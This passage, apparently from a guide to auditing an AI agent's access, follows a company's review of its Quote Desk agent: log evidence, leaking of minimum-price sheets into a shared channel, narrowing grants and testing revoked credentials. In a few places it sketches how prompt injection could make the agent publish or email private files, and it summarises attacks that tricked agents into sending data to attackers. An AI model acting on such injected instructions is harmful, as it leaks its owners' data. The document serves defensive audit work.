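### Comparing reach with 30 days of recorded use

An item may have no log entry because the agent did not use it or because no log covered it. For each grant, let $R$ be the set of items the agent can reach, $U$ the set with recorded use, and $L$ the set for which the logs would have recorded any use during the 30 days.

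| Conclusion | Items |
|---|---|
| Used | $U$ |
| Not used | $(R \cap L) \setminus U$ |
| No recorded use, and no way to tell | $R \setminus (L \cup U)$ |

Tarn Valley's edition of Workspace records API calls. To check that the logs capture the agent's reads, the auditor has it read a marked file and finds the entries the next day. The November logs show that the agent read 410 files with Lena's grant and 260 with Marek's. It read 190 files with both, so it read 480 different files, or 3.4% of the 14,000 it could reach. The auditor can reasonably conclude that the agent did not download the other 13,520 through these grants, though it may have seen their titles in search results.

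On Microsoft 365, the audit log lists 650 files, all on one SharePoint site called Drawings. The company had not turned on the more detailed log of requests to Microsoft Graph, and the auditor has not tested whether receiving an excerpt of a file in search results leaves the same entry as opening it. The auditor can therefore conclude only that the other 79,350 files have no recorded use, which is a weaker finding than the one for Drive.

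The GitHub evidence is even less complete, because GitHub keeps records of clones for only seven days and Tarn Valley had neither exported nor streamed them. Between 24 and 30 November, the agent cloned two of the App's three repositories. It may have cloned the third in the previous 23 days, or read its files through API requests, which the company wasn't recording.

Iris's token has no recorded use, but listing it as "unused" would probably be wrong. The token is at least 20 months old and still works. GitHub revokes OAuth app tokens that go unused for a year, so somebody or something must have used this one since December 2025. It may have been the agent's server running an old scheduled job, or someone who copied the settings file.

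Low use is a good reason to narrow a grant, but a 30-day log can miss seasonal work. Quote Desk's owner explains that the agent reads old price lists every January to prepare the annual review. If the auditor had removed everything without a log entry in November, that job would have failed five weeks later.

### From private files to a shared channel

The Drive grants can't send anything, and the chat key can't open a file. Together they let Quote Desk take information from a private file and show it to people who cannot open that file. The sales channel has 40 members, 34 employees and six outside contractors. Eight people can open a sheet of minimum prices in Drive, and five of them are in the channel. If the agent quotes the sheet there, the other 35 members see figures from a file they have no right to open. For an item $x$ with readers $A(x)$ and a channel with members $M$, the people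 who gain access this way are

$$M \setminus A(x)$$

In November the agent posted seven messages with figures from the minimum-price sheets, each less than a minute after it downloaded the sheet. Members had asked how low a quote could go.

This arrangement is an ordinary product feature. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes shared agents that gather context from connected apps and files and work in ChatGPT or Slack. Kolhe's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (2026) argues that under OAuth, the platform checks whether the account behind the agent may read a file, but nobody checks whether everyone who sees the answer may read it too. In an example Kolhe takes from the OpenID Foundation, a finance chief's agent answers a junior analyst's question about the pay budget in a Slack channel, and the whole channel learns the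 chief executive's salary.

Kolhe's remedy is to work out who will see the answer before the agent fetches anything, then let it read only what all of them may read. If $U_m(t)$ is what member $m$ may read at time $t$, the agent's reach for that channel becomes

$$R_M(t) = R(t) \cap \bigcap_{m \in M} U_m(t)$$

This would have kept the minimum prices out of the channel, but it would also have stopped most of the agent's useful work. One new member with few rights can make the agent nearly useless to the other 40. All 34 employees can open 310 of the 480 Drive files that the agent read in November, but the contractors can open only 12 of them. With the contractors in the channel, the agent would have to answer from those 12 files.

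Kolhe, who leads product strategy for Okta's AI agents business, supports the argument with four serious vulnerabilities from 2025. In three, an attacker tricked an agent into sending data to the attacker's own server, and in the fourth, the attacker impersonated a user. None involved a colleague reading too much in a shared channel, and the remedy would not have stopped most of the attacks. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot attack, for instance, the intended audience was the victim alone, who was entitled to read everything Copilot retrieved. The four cases do support Kolhe's broader point that platforms check what an agent reads more carefully than where it sends the result, but they don't show how often colleagues see too much.

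The rule also checks rights only when the agent answers, so someone who joins the channel next month may be able to scroll back and read the answer. And an agent can combine files that everyone is allowed to open and produce something more sensitive, such as a customer's total spending calculated from 50 separate orders. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, treats it as an open question how sensitive such combined answers are and who may see them.

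Some companies want an agent to share more than its readers could open themselves. Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions* presents this as a benefit. Its example agent, BudgetBot, gives department leads budget figures, or even full documents, from finance pages they can't open. Kolhe's rule would forbid that. For an audit, it is more useful to ask whether someone with authority over the files approved sharing their contents with this audience, which nobody at Tarn Valley had done.

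Data can also leave through GitHub and the browser. Iris's token can write to two public repositories, so a prompt injection could make the agent publish a price sheet there. It could also make the agent email one from Marek's browser. Three sources (Drive, Microsoft 365 and private code) and three outlets (the channel, GitHub and the browser) make nine routes. Removing the token and the browser session reduces that to three.

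### Removing and narrowing access

The smallest change on Drive would be to delete Marek's grant. Quote Desk would lose only six of the 480 files it read, because Lena can open the rest, but its total reach would fall only from 14,000 files to 12,000. The auditor instead proposes a separate Google account for the agent, with permission to view one folder of 600 price files, including the old lists it needs in January. The account could also open 900 files shared with the whole company.

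| Platform | Reach before | Change | Reach after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 14,000 files | Delete both employees' grants and connect the separate account | 1,500 files |
| Microsoft 365 | 80,000 files | Replace Files.Read.All with read access to the Drawings site | 2,500 files |
| GitHub | 120 repositories, read and change | Revoke Iris's token and keep the GitHub App | 3 repositories, read only |

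The agent can now reach 4,000 files, down from 94,000. It keeps access to everything it used in November except nine sheets of minimum prices, which the sales director wants kept out of the folder. The director also moves the contractors to a channel where the agent can't post, and records a decision that the 34 employees may see the contents of the remaining files.

The auditor removes the access outside OAuth at the same time. Lena changes her portal password, and the supplier creates a separate account for the agent. A new chat key that works only in the sales channel replaces the old one. Marek deletes the laptop copy and signs out of the browser it used. If he needed a local agent, he could follow NIST's suggestion and run it in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container.

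The auditor also checks whether anyone used Iris's token to invite outside accounts, because those accounts would keep their access after the token is revoked. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from an industry group, requires companies that retire an agent to revoke any rights it passed on to others. The auditor looks through the organization's outside collaborators, and Iris can explain every one.

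In a routine audit, the company can set up the new access, let the agent run on it for a day and then remove the old grants. If there is any sign of theft, it should revoke the old grants first, even though the agent will stop working.

### Testing that the old credentials fail

The auditor has to try a revoked credential to find out whether it still works, because a confirmation message in an admin console shows only that someone requested the revocation. *SRG APP 000990 API 001680*, a check from a security requirements guide for APIs, calls for simulating a revocation, making sure the service refuses further access, and confirming that the log shows who revoked the access, when and why.

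Before the change, the auditor uses each old credential to open a harmless marked item. Without this step, a later refusal could be due to a mistyped address or an expired token rather than the revocation. The auditor records the time of every test so that nobody mistakes these requests for the agent's work. The auditor repeats the requests immediately after the change and again after the old access tokens should have expired.

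At Tarn Valley, Google rejects the old access and refresh tokens immediately. GitHub rejects Iris's token, the supplier's portal rejects Lena's old password, and the old chat key fails. Marek's browser prompts him for a password when he opens Drive.

Microsoft 365 needs a different test because the agent keeps its identity and only its permission has changed. The agent should be able to open a file on the Drawings site but not a payroll file. But the payroll file opens for another 41 minutes, until the last access token with the old permission expires. The auditor then requests a new token and tries both files again, and only the drawing opens.

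Google's log doesn't record why a grant was revoked, so the auditor writes the reason in the audit file. A week later, they list the grants again to check whether an employee has reconnected the old version.

If an outside supplier held the tokens, Tarn Valley couldn't run most of these tests. It would have to check that the grant was gone and that no new API calls appeared, or ask the supplier to try the old tokens. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request that tells an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens. This would speed up revocation across many services, but it would not cover the Microsoft permission, which belongs to no user. Someone would also still have to test the result. The February version of this internet draft was set to expire on 29 August.

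### How the audit compares with government guidance

The procedure follows the Australian Signals Directorate's advice on registers, least privilege and regular audits of privilege changes. In one example from the guidance, a company evaluates permissions only once. Its procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, mail and contracts, and an attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits that access. The attacker approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because the entries come from a trusted agent. Iris's token could have led to something similar in Tarn Valley's code, so the company should repeat the audit, perhaps every quarter and whenever the agent gets a new tool.

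Tarn Valley still falls short of the guidance in other ways. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when a job ends, but the new chat key has no expiry date. It also advises companies to log an agent's prompts, tool calls and decisions, which Quote Desk does not do. Finally, it says companies should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Preparing quotes did not qualify in November, but it might now that the agent can no longer reach the minimum prices.

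The Coalition for Secure AI suggests questions that a company should be able to answer from its logs, including which permissions an agent had at a given time and which person and agent were behind each action. Tarn Valley can list Quote Desk's permissions for 1 December, but for most of the agent's actions in November, it can't identify the person who asked.

### The audit's findings

A finding is "proved" if a record supports it directly, and "inferred" if it depends on a further assumption, such as a log being complete.

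| Finding | Status | Record that settles it, or would |
|---|---|---|
| The agent held Drive grants from Lena and Marek | Proved | Google's token list |
| It could read 14,000 Drive files on 1 December | Proved | The two employees' file lists, compared by ID |
| It could read the same 14,000 on 1 November | Unknown | Drive's log of sharing changes during November |
| It read 480 Drive files in November | Proved | Drive log entries that identify the agent's project |
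| It did not download the other 13,520 with these grants | Inferred | A complete Drive log; one marked file suggests that it is complete |
| It could read every file in Microsoft 365 | Proved | The permission in Entra, and the payroll file it opened in the test |
| It read only the Drawings site | Inferred | The Microsoft Graph activity log, which was off |
| It cloned two repositories between 24 and 30 November | Proved | GitHub's Git events |
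| It left the third repository unread all month | Unknown | Git events and API requests saved since 1 November |
| Somebody used Iris's token in the past year | Inferred | Streamed API requests with the token's hash |
| Who used that token | Unknown | The same requests, with network addresses, and the server's own logs |
| The agent took minimum prices from Drive to the channel | Inferred | A log of its tool calls; the messages and download times match |
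| It opened files through Marek's browser | Unknown | The browser's history and the agent's files on the laptop, if Marek hasn't deleted them |
| The old credentials no longer work | Proved | Requests that succeeded before the change and failed after it |
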